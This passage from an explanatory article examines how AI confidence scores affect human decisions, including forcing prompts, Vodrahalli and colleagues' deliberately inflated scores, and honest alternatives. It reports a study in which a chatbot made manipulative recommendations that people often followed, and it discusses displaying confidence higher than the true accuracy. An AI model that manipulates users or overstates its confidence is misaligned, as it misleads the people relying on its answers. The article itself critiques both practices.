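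*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested forcing in longer conversations, with 150 people and a chatbot that made manipulative recommendations. Without protection, people followed 72% of the recommendations. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 54%, but a warning that also required a written reply had no detectable benefit. Each group had only 30 people, and the study was about manipulation rather than confidence. The paper also cites an experiment by Vejandla and others in which forcing failed to correct for a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies.

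Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. A good confidence score could help select those cases. For example, a payroll assistant might ask for the user's own answer first when its confidence is below 70%, and otherwise reply immediately. This would mostly delay answers that need more thought, although users would still receive the assistant's confident errors immediately.

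### Changing the score to suit the reader

If people misread scores in a consistent way, a designer could alter the scores to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did this in four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting income. People answered on a sliding scale, saw "AI" advice and its confidence, and could then adjust their answer. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants.

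The researchers used data from these tasks to model when people changed their answers and by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that the model predicted would most improve people's final answers. Their rule multiplies the log-odds of the advice by one number and adds another, but doesn't change the recommended answer. For example, if the rule only added 1, a score of 60% would become 80%, 90% would become 96%, and no score would be below 73%.

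The best rule for altering the scores made the advice look more confident than it was. In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, half of whom saw the altered scores, accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. Among new participants in Britain, altered scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

Inflated scores probably helped because these people followed the advice too little. In the original data, they dated 76% of the paintings correctly after seeing advice that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting it. But in the film-question experiments described earlier, people followed a chatbot's wrong answers far too readily, and inflated scores would probably have made that worse.

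The same adjustment can help one reader and harm another. Suppose a cautious reader in effect takes the square root of a score's odds, so that 95% seems like 81% and 80% seems like 67%. A designer can compensate by squaring the odds before displaying the score. A literal reader takes every score at face value. As before, a check costs 10, an accepted error costs 100, and both readers accept answers they think are more than 90% likely to be right.

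| Chance that the answer is right | Honest score | What the cautious reader does | What the literal reader does | Altered score | What the cautious reader does | What the literal reader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | Checks | Accepts | 99.7% | Accepts | Accepts |
| 80% | 80% | Checks | Checks | 94% | Checks | Accepts |
| Total expected cost of one answer of each kind | – | 20 | 15 | – | 15 | 25 |

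The altered scores leave the cautious reader better off by 5 and the literal reader worse off by 10. If the two kinds of answer are equally common, altering the scores helps overall only when more than two thirds of users are cautious. A designer could instead fit a separate adjustment to each user, which Vodrahalli and colleagues did not do. This would require a record of how each user had responded to past scores.

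Readers can also change how they interpret scores. If the cautious reader learns from another chatbot to take scores at face value, the altered scores will start to cause them the same losses as the literal reader. The literal reader will find that one in five answers marked 94% is wrong, and may learn to discount the scores or stop trusting the system. If the designer then inflates the scores further, they will cluster near 100% and become harder to tell apart.

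Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study this kind of adaptation, and their participants never learned which answers were right. Dhuliawala and colleagues say their findings on confident errors don't contradict the benefits of inflated scores, partly because evidence about effects over time is lacking.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered scores can mislead people, and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use. A designer who displayed 94% for answers with an 80% chance of being right could not truthfully explain what the number meant. The score might also mislead people it was never adjusted for, such as a manager who reviews the decision later.

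Some adjustments avoid this problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating scores separately for each level of the reader's own confidence. This also changes what a reader sees, but each score still matches how often such answers are right. Choosing a phrase according to how readers interpret it can be honest for the same reason.

A designer could also leave the score alone and help the reader act on it. Under the cost rule used in these examples, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth checking if a mistake would cost more than five times as much as the check. At 95%, a mistake would have to cost more than 20 times as much. A display could state this threshold beside the score, and it would be true for both cautious and literal readers. None of the experiments described here tested such a note.
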